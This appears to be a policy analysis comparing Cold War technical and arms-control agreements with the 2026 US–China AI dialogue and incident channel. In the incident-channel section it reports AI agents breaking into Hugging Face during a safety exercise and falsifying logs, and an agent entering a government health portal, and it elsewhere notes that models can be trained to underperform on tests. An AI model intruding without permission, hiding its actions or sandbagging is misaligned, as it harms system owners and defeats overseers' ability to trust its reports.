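### Nuclear winter

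Climate scientists also studied how smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block sunlight and cool the ground for months. American scientists calculated this effect in 1983 with a model that treated the atmosphere as a single column of air. Robock (2023), in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, credits Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov of the Soviet Academy with the first three-dimensional calculation, published the same year. They too found severe cooling over land, but they used an outdated American model and assumed a very large war, with 10,000 megatons of explosions.

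People involved in the environmental agreement took part in this research. Budyko and Izrael, two of the main Soviet figures in the climate exchanges, published a book on climatic catastrophes with Georgy Golitsyn in 1986 that discussed nuclear war. Aleksandrov had worked at an American atmospheric research centre in Colorado in the late 1970s, probably through the same exchanges. Anisimov and colleagues call an assessment of nuclear winter one of the agreement's notable products, but the book they cite for it came from an international scientific committee. The agreement may have helped Soviet scientists join the research, but the research did not depend on it.

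The effect on arms control is harder to judge. Gorbachev said in a 2000 interview that knowing about nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act, which supports Robock's title. But he said this long afterwards, and he also had economic and political reasons to want fewer weapons. Warnings about nuclear war were also useful to the Soviet campaign against American missiles in Europe. American intelligence analysts interviewed a Soviet defector who knew the researchers, but the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* still concluded that the private views of Soviet leaders were unknown.

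### Acid rain in Europe

The historian Rachel Rothschild uses a European example to argue for technical cooperation. In the early 1970s, Norwegian scientists were studying acid rain, much of it caused by pollution from other countries. They proposed a network of measuring stations across the continent. The network, known as EMEP, began work in 1977 under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which included countries from both blocs.

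According to New York University's summary of her research, *Environmental cooperation in 1970s helped ease Cold War tensions* (2016), Norway first persuaded the Soviet Union and its allies to join the monitoring. It then used these contacts to win their support for negotiations on acid rain, which put pressure on Western polluters to take part. The negotiations led to a convention on cross-border air pollution, signed in November 1979. The summary credits Norwegian scientists and environmental officials with the initiative, whereas other historians had credited Brezhnev.

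This is a convincing example of joint research leading to a political agreement. But the agreement was about pollution, and Rothschild's (2016) main evidence concerns Norway and the Soviet bloc, so the example provides little evidence about American–Soviet arms control. Rothschild also stresses that détente and worries about national security shaped the network. The network came after the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which the United States, Canada and nearly all the European states agreed on principles for security and cooperation, so the scientists had already benefited from an earlier political agreement.

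### Evidence against a strong effect

American presidents treated the technical agreements as expendable. Kissinger thought them politically unimportant in 1972. Carter and Reagan both cut joint research while still observing the SALT limits. Governments are unlikely to keep an arms treaty to protect programmes they are willing to cut first.

The cuts may have helped arms control in a different way. After martial law in Poland, Reagan could show his anger by ending research agreements and leave the missile talks alone. If he had had nothing else to cancel, he might have cancelled the talks. Technical agreements would then be useful as a way to protect arms talks, though this would be hard on the scientists. But Reagan imposed other sanctions too, so he probably didn't need to end the research agreements to spare the talks.

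The claim that benefits give each side something to lose has the least support. Soviet leaders invaded Afghanistan although they seem to have expected to lose cooperation, and they expanded a secret biological weapons programme while their doctors were working with Americans. The agreements of 1972–1974 are a relevant test of the claim because Nixon had them in mind when he made it, though one could object that their benefits were too small for the test to be fair.

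Groups with a stake in the agreements had more influence, mostly over their own programmes. American agencies defended exchanges that were cheap and useful, but had no reason to take a position on missile launchers. Seismologists were unusual because their ordinary work could help verify a test ban. Several publicly advocated one, as Nixon might have hoped, though they were arguing against a Republican administration.

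Arms control had a clearer influence on technical cooperation. The joint spaceflight got its firm date at the 1972 summit, which depended on SALT, and the dispute over missile defence later delayed a new space agreement. Arms negotiations could therefore help start technical work or hinder it, but they were not needed to keep it going, as the example of health and environmental research shows.

### Leaders who wanted both

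It is hard to tell whether either kind of agreement sustained the other, mainly because the same leaders approved both. Nixon and Brezhnev wanted better relations in 1972, and so did Reagan and Gorbachev after 1985. Each pair signed both arms and technical agreements, and would have done so even if neither kind affected the other. Washington also treated détente as indivisible, as Pulcini describes, which strengthened this pattern.

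Separating these explanations requires cases in which technical cooperation changed for some reason other than the leaders' wishes. Expiry dates set years in advance come close to providing such cases, because after martial law was declared in Poland they helped save the ocean agreement and end the space agreement. But there was only one set of strategic arms talks, so nobody can compare how the talks went with and without a particular agreement.

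A more practical test is to compare different negotiations under the same leaders. If contacts between scientists matter, a negotiation that can draw on years of related joint research should advance faster than one that cannot. The talks on nuclear testing could draw on joint research by seismologists, while the talks on chemical weapons had no comparable programme. Yet at their June 1990 summit, George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed both the new rules on nuclear tests and an agreement to stop producing chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. One comparison proves little, but this one suggests that the leaders' wishes mattered more than the scientists' contacts.

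India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them, despite very little scientific cooperation. Argentina and Brazil agreed to cooperate on nuclear energy in 1980 and set up a joint inspection agency in 1991, the sequence supporters of pairing would expect. But both countries replaced military governments with civilian ones between those dates, so here too political change, rather than the earlier cooperation, may explain the later agreement.

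On present evidence, both kinds of agreement rose and fell mostly because of what leaders wanted. Technical contacts sometimes made an arms control project easier once leaders wanted it, and Semipalatinsk is the best example. There is no good example of these contacts keeping an arms agreement alive after either government had decided to leave it.

Agreements that continued unless someone ended them tended to last longer than those that needed a new signature, although the SALT limits outlasted their legal term. Arrangements hosted by international bodies also tended to last, but these were projects that many countries wanted anyway. Verification mattered for weapons agreements and hardly at all for research agreements. The table has only eleven cases, chosen with their outcomes already known, so it can suggest why some agreements lasted but cannot test those explanations. "Lasted" here means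 only that an arrangement continued, whether or not both sides kept to it.

| Case | Host | Expiry date | Benefit to each country | Dependence on summits | Verification | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | The two governments | None; six months' notice to leave | No costly race in defences | Signed at one, then low | Satellites | Until American withdrawal in 2002 |
| SALT limits | The two governments | 1977 for SALT I; 1985 for SALT II | A known ceiling on the other's forces | High | Satellites | Observed without legal force until 1986 |
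| Incidents at Sea | The two navies | Renews every three years unless one side gives notice | Fewer collisions | Low | Each navy's own observations | In force in 2026 |
| Environment | Joint committee | Renewed every five years unless one side gave notice | Data and fieldwork | Moderate; work shrank without senior contacts | None needed | Until a successor in 1994 |
| Health | Joint committee | Five-year terms | Patients, records and treatments | Low; began before the summit | None needed | Survived the sanctions |
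| Space | NASA and the Soviet Academy | Five-year terms; both sides had to extend | Prestige, then places on Soviet satellites | High | None needed | Lapsed in 1982; new agreement in 1987 |
| Science and technology | Joint commission | Fixed term | Uneven; best in physics | High | None needed | Lapsed in 1982; narrower agreement in 1989 |
| Fusion reactor design | International Atomic Energy Agency | No bilateral term | Shared costs and ideas | Low until 1985 | None needed | Continued and led to ITER |
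| Smallpox eradication | WHO | None; ended with the disease | No more vaccination costs | None | Independent commissions | Completed in 1980 |
| European acid rain monitoring | UN Economic Commission for Europe | None | Knowledge of pollution from abroad | Low | Measuring stations | Still operating |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Its member states | None | A ban on rivals' weapons | Low | None | In force, but secretly broken by the Soviet Union |

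## The US–China AI dialogue and what the precedents suggest for it

Chinese President Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. He and President Donald Trump agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI and set up a separate line to warn each other of AI incidents. They announced these steps together with tariff cuts, drug enforcement and the lease of two giant pandas, so the AI dialogue was part of a package from the start.

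### What the two governments announced

The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes its main sentence on AI, which gives the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. A day later, Xinhua published China's list of eight points in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), where AI is seventh, between the points on drugs and pandas.

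The two accounts agree on what the dialogue and the incident channel are for, but not on the name. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to call the technology super intelligence. China called the talks the AI Dialogue, and its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint reported. The difference could matter later because superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than any person. A government that wanted to keep quiet about an accident with an ordinary model could argue that it was not a superintelligence incident. Neither government has defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what the two governments would tell each other.

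The White House promised the next exchange by November, and China promised it in November. Both called it the "next" exchange without identifying the previous one. The previous one may have been the talks on the incident channel that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit.

The trade measures were more specific. Each country would cut tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods, and a Board of Trade, which grew out of a summit in Beijing in May, would work out the details. The two governments extended their trade truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. At their earlier meetings they had agreed to set up an investment mechanism. The Chinese government added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Nothing on China's list is conditional on anything else, so the two governments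 paired these issues with little open linkage, as in Moscow in 1972.

### The November meeting

On 10 November Bessent said in New York that Trump's next meeting with Xi would advance the AI dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command.

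Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent described a firmer result, saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

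The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more coordination on AI safety and says AI must always remain under human control, but he does not mention weapons or armies. So far only American officials have described an agreement on military AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how such an agreement would work in practice.

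It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue met. Reports of the summit describe a conversation between Trump and Xi and mention no session of AI officials. Neither government appears to have named anyone to lead the talks, though Bessent has spoken publicly most often for the American side. If the conversation counts as the November round, the two presidents led it themselves, and it produced general principles but no joint text on AI. The Board of Trade is further along. It held its first session by video on 13 November, and its agriculture working group plans to meet soon, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

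### Earlier steps

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, a Bulgarian report based on Chinese state radio, describes an exchange of views on technical risks and global governance. The Chinese delegation said it was ready to work towards global rules and standards for AI, and complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. No second round followed before Joe Biden left office.

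On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not create a body to follow up on the statement. Nor did the statement depend on continuing arms talks, because China had suspended those in July over American arms sales to Taiwan.

A month later the two governments renewed their science and technology agreement, which dates from January 1979 and had lapsed in August 2024 after two short extensions. The new version runs for five years and covers only basic research. American officials left out critical and emerging technologies, which include AI, and added rules on data sharing and researchers' safety. The United States and the Soviet Union had made a similar bargain in their narrower science agreement of 1989.

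Trump has kept the talks but taken a harder line on their purpose. In September his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Chinese delegation had said in Geneva that it wanted global rules, so the two sides may want different things from the talks.

Chinese specialists have been more hopeful. After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, published by DigiChina, a Stanford University forum, presents specialists' more guarded views of the new channels for consultation. The weeks before the summit were tense. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes American sanctions on Chinese companies and a memorandum in which Kratsios accused Chinese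 entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI.

### Other dangers on the agenda

Nuclear weapons are the only other catastrophic risk on which Trump and Xi have agreed to hold talks. After their own meeting on 19 November, they met President Vladimir Putin for about 70 minutes, and all three signed a short declaration. The declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes that the three leaders set no deadline or format and did not commit to a treaty.

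That dialogue may not lead to limits on weapons. A Chinese expert told the state newspaper Global Times that three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). The United States faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union was still catching up. SALT became possible once the two forces were closer in size.

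The three-way declaration does not mention AI, biosecurity or climate, and the Chinese list from September also leaves out biosecurity and climate. On energy, the three leaders promised to produce more refined petroleum. A package that paired AI with nuclear weapons could therefore build on talks that leaders have already announced, but pairing AI with disease or climate would need new political support.

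### Where the comparison with 1972 breaks down

The governments that signed the SALT agreements owned every missile the agreements covered, but private companies build the leading AI systems, so a government may learn of an accident only if a company reports it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents. Trump may resist such rules, since he said on 19 November that he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

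AI also changes faster than missiles did. Negotiators spent almost seven years on SALT II, and limiting launchers was still useful throughout that time, even though warheads had multiplied. A limit on AI could go out of date much sooner. Suppose the two countries capped the computing power that a developer may use to train a model, and better methods halved the computing needed for a given result every year. After five years, the length of the SALT I freeze, a developer within the cap could train a model that would have needed 32 (2⁵) times the cap at the start. The cap would still be in place but would restrain developers much less. MIRVs weakened the limits on launchers in a similar way.

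Computing power is a rough measure of what a model can do, and nobody has agreed on a better one. Test scores depend on which tools the examiners give the model and how hard they try to get good answers from it. A developer can also train a model to do well on a particular test or to do worse than it could. By contrast, American and Soviet officials both knew what a launcher was, even when they argued about whether a silo was for a missile or a control centre.

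Verification would be harder too. Satellite photographs can show a data centre and its power lines, but not whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or recommending films. Someone can copy a finished model onto ordinary disks and move it. Companies also rent computing abroad, so even the location of a country's computing can be uncertain. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips through data centres in other countries.

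Inspecting AI would be more like inspecting biology than missiles. An inspector at a vaccine plant may need to know what the managers intend, and an inspector at an AI laboratory would often have the same problem. The Biological Weapons Convention is a warning against relying on a broad promise about intentions that nobody can check.

The biggest difference is that the United States and China are competing over AI, the very subject of their talks. American and Soviet scientists could share a good deal of research on heart disease and earthquakes without helping a rival's army. But a test of whether an AI model can break into a computer network, for example, may help a developer train a model that does it better. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.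 He thought the September summit might already have achieved nearly as much as relations could support.

Some safety work is easier to share. Engineers could agree on what an incident report should contain, or compare ways of cutting off a system that has escaped its controls, without disclosing how they train their models. The Apollo and Soyuz engineers likewise had to match only the parts of their docking gear that touched. Even these exchanges would need limits, because a detailed account of why a safeguard failed could help an attacker.

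### What the incident channel would need

The incident channel depends much less on measuring capability than an arms limit does. Similarly, the naval rules of 1972 let captains avoid collisions without any agreement on how many ships each side should have. A September 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is an even closer model. The two countries promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war. They also promised a warning if their early-warning systems picked up unidentified objects or signs of interference.

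Those negotiators had a fairly clear event to describe. For AI, Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an autonomous agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) getting into computers in either country without permission. VOA cites a recent case in which nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. Both victims were outside China, but such agents could get into Chinese computers too.

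Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would set a higher threshold than Triolo, focusing on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack by an AI system that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold would give early warning but might produce so many messages that officials stopped reading them carefully, while a high one might mean that the first message arrived after the damage was done.

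If an American AI agent got into a Chinese hospital's network, the company responsible for it would first have to notice and tell the US government. Officials would then decide whether the case met the threshold for a warning and, if it did, send one to a contact in Beijing, who would need enough technical knowledge to help the hospital stop the agent. Each step takes time, and meanwhile the Chinese government might conclude that the Americans had attacked on purpose. A warning would be most valuable then, but also hardest to believe, because a deliberate attacker could send the same message.

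Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. A government has a reason to report an accident, because doing so could prevent retaliation, but it would be unlikely to report its own attack. She thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful during periods of tension if both sides protect the sensitive information they exchange.

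A channel also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US Secretary of Defense. Military hotlines already existed, and the refusal was a way to show anger. Technical staff could probably keep talking more easily than ministers, if their leaders let them.

### What each kind of quarrel ends first

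China's reaction to a past dispute gives some idea of what might happen to the AI dialogue. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on climate, drugs, crime and the return of illegal immigrants. Climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met that November. The military talks did not recover until after another summit a year later.

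One of the military meetings that China cancelled over a politician's visit dealt with safety at sea. It was the nearest equivalent to the yearly reviews that the American and Soviet navies held even after the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner. This weakens the argument that professional contacts between navies are naturally durable. The American and Soviet contacts lasted in the 1980s because both governments allowed them to.

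Disputes over technology, by contrast, did not stop the two governments from signing an agreement in 2024 or meeting in 2026. On 2 December 2024 the United States imposed new controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and some other materials to the United States the next day, but it signed the renewed science agreement on 13 December. In November 2026 the new US rule on chips in overseas data centres was published three days before the Shenzhen meeting and took effect on the day of the meeting. It requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, but Xi went ahead with the meeting. Brezhnev made a similar choice in May 1972,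 when he received Nixon two weeks after the United States mined Haiphong harbour.

These cases suggest that China tends to suspend talks over Taiwan and to restrict trade in response to export controls. This pattern is based on only a handful of events, and China might respond differently to a much harsher chip rule. Still, Taiwan looks like a bigger threat than export controls to regular meetings of officials. On 19 November Xi warned Trump to do the right thing on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations. The Heritage Foundation (2026) reported in September that a White House review was holding up an arms package worth more than $14 billion for Taiwan. If Trump approved it, Beijing would have a new reason to suspend talks.

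### Three possible pairings

Neither government has proposed a package covering AI and other catastrophic risks. The table compares three possible pairings on the features that seemed to matter for the American–Soviet agreements. Its last two rows are inferences from China's earlier reactions and existing American export rules.

| | AI and nuclear command | AI and disease | AI and climate |
|---|---|---|---|
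| Possible joint work | Human control of launch decisions; warnings of system failures | Outbreak data; screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Weather forecasting; electricity use by data centres |
| Host | The two governments, possibly with Russia | WHO or scientific academies | United Nations climate and weather bodies |
| Expiry date | None for the 2024 statement | Depends on a new agreement | Depends on a new agreement |
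| Benefit to each country | Less risk of war by mistake | Earlier warning of epidemics | Better forecasts |
| Dependence on summits | High | Low if scientists run it | High for government talks |
| Verification | Very difficult | Not needed for sharing data | Not needed for research |
| First loss in a Taiwan crisis | Meetings of officers and arms officials | Official visits | Government talks |
| First loss from new export controls | Exchanges on AI testing | Laboratory equipment and data | Access to advanced chips |

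Nuclear command is the easiest issue to start pairing with AI talks. Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Trump and Xi seem to have extended that principle to major military operations. Both countries would gain from knowing that the other would not let a computer start a war, and neither would have to reduce its forces. A simple promise could also survive a Taiwan crisis, even if China cancelled the related meetings, because the two countries could keep it without talking to each other.

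But a promise of human control doesn't settle how much AI can influence the decision. Suppose a warning system reports incoming missiles and a president has ten minutes to respond. If AI has chosen which sensor readings the president sees and recommended a response, the president still makes the decision but may have no time to question the advice. Neither country is likely to let the other inspect the software in its command system, but they could describe their procedures in general terms, agree on which steps always need a person, and warn each other if a system failed. Joining these talks to the new three-way dialogue would bring in Russia, which makes sense for nuclear weapons, but arguments about the war in Ukraine could then disrupt the AI talks.

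The scientific case for cooperation is strongest for disease, but the political conditions are among the worst. Viruses cross borders, and each country benefits when the other reports an outbreak early. AI adds a shared danger because a model might help someone design or make a more dangerous pathogen. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can reduce this risk by checking each order against a list of dangerous sequences before shipping it. If screening were common in only one country, a buyer could order from the other, so both would gain from similar rules. In 2021 scientists at Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University worked with an international network of academies to produce guidelines on responsible conduct in biological research.

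Both superpowers could accept WHO as the host of the smallpox campaign, but the United States left the organisation in January 2026. American officials could still join particular projects or work through scientific academies, though neither option would have the same reach. The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 is another obstacle. The White House website features a page called "Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19", and China rejects that explanation. In May 2025 Trump also ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous virus research in China.

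New export controls could affect joint work on disease sooner than a Taiwan crisis would. In January 2025 the Commerce Department restricted exports of some advanced laboratory instruments, partly because the data they produce could help train AI models for biology. When China suspended cooperation with the United States on several subjects over Taiwan in 2022, health was not among them. That may be because little official health cooperation was left after the pandemic, so it is only weak evidence that disease work would be safe from a Taiwan crisis.

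The Soviet smallpox weapon is a warning here too. A joint programme on outbreaks would not show either government what the other's military laboratories were doing. Officials who presented it as a check on biological weapons would be overstating what it could do.

Climate looks like the natural successor to the environmental agreement of 1972. The United States and China together produce more than 40 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, and scientists could use AI to improve forecasts of floods and storms. Better forecasts help both countries, and this research needs no inspections. The subjects also overlap because the data centres that train AI use a lot of electricity.

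However, climate cooperation now lacks the political support that environmental cooperation had in 1972. Trump has taken the United States out of the Paris climate agreement and in January 2026 ordered its withdrawal from the United Nations convention under which that agreement was adopted. Nixon cared little about the environment but thought that acting on it would help him win votes. Adding climate to the AI dialogue now would give American opponents of climate policy a reason to oppose the AI talks too. China suspended government climate talks with the United States over Taiwan in 2022, and such talks would be an obvious thing for it to suspend in another Taiwan crisis. Weather services could continue to exchange data through the World Meteorological Organization whatever happened to a bilateral package.

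### The case for pairing

People who want broader American–Chinese cooperation mostly talk about trade and AI, and seldom about AI and other catastrophic risks. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing called trade an anchor and said it should advance alongside a stable strategic relationship. George Chen, a partner at The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told The Straits Times that starting with something easier, such as farm trade, could build mutual trust. Neither proposed adding biosecurity or climate, but Chen's argument about trust would apply to them too.

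The claim that benefits give a government something to lose has a little more support in 2026 than it had in the 1970s. When reporters asked Trump on 16 November about disagreements in his administration over how hard to press China, he replied, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there," according to HeadTopics, which also refers to American press reports that he had put off tougher chip limits. The delayed arms package for Taiwan may be another example of restraint, since Trump has called such sales "a very good negotiating chip". But he was probably protecting the summit and a trade deal, and there is no sign that he held back for the sake of the AI dialogue. His government also issued the overseas chip rule on 16 November.

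More contacts could help the AI dialogue, as the earthquake exchanges helped the seismologists at Semipalatinsk. Biologists who already screen DNA orders, or officers who already handle military hotlines, would know whom to call and what their counterparts could disclose. General goodwill from cooperation on pandas or soybeans would help little. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic aim for now is a conversation about how each country sees the risks of advanced AI. That conversation might go better between people who have worked together before, provided they also know about AI.

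A package can also provide a ready framework. The Board of Trade already meets, and its officials have a list of tasks. If the AI dialogue had similar working groups and a fixed calendar, a new administration could revive it without starting negotiations over, as Reagan revived the environmental committee in 1985. The dialogue could have working groups and a calendar without being part of a package, however.

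### The case for keeping AI separate

Pairing AI talks with talks on other risks becomes dangerous when a dispute over one issue can halt all of them. In 2021 Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, told John Kerry, the American climate envoy, that climate cooperation could not remain an oasis if the rest of the relationship was a desert. Kerry had argued that climate should be kept separate from other disputes. China acted on Wang's position in 2022, when it suspended climate talks. If China treats AI the same way, a formal package would give it more areas of cooperation to suspend together.

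Bessent has in effect argued for separating AI safety from rivalry. He said the agreement to keep people in charge of military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and that competition would not affect it. He also defended chip controls and wanted American laboratories to keep their lead. Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, described this as trying to manage the risks jointly while Washington keeps its technological advantage. China accepted that combination for at least a day in Shenzhen. Chinese leaders may find it harder to accept if they come to see the AI dialogue as a way to make the chip controls look respectable.

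Governments can also easily suspend technical work as a sanction. Carter and Reagan cut joint research partly because doing so did them little harm at home, and China chose what to suspend in 2022 for similar reasons. Xi now praises cooperation on drugs and on returning illegal immigrants, both of which China suspended that year. A broad package of research on AI, disease and climate would create many more visits and meetings to cancel. Cancelling a few scientific visits might be better than cutting off the incident channel, but only if leaders saw the two as separate, and in a single package they might cancel both.

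AI could also take attention away from older dangers. Trump and Xi had about an hour in Shenzhen. Split evenly among trade, Iran and oil shipping, Taiwan, crime, and AI, that would have left twelve minutes for each, and less with interpreters. The 70 minutes with Putin had to cover nuclear weapons, several wars, and United Nations reform. Officials can do more than presidents in a short time, but there are also few experts on nuclear command or dangerous pathogens. There is no direct evidence yet that AI has displaced nuclear talks, and a shared subject such as human control could bring them some attention.

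The argument against pairing is strongest for the incident channel, since the two countries will need it most when relations are bad. They could announce it at summits alongside other agreements and still run it separately, with its own staff, no expiry date and no conditions about trade or Taiwan. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents worked on those terms and remained in force through the crises over Afghanistan and Poland. An interruption to the AI dialogue would do less harm, because its members would mostly be comparing tests and discussing future risks.

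The next Trump–Xi meeting will probably take place in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, less than a month before the trade truce expires. BigGo Finance reported that the two leaders had agreed to maintain the truce, but Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, expected its fate to depend on the Miami meeting. Neither government has said whether the incident channel will be working by then.
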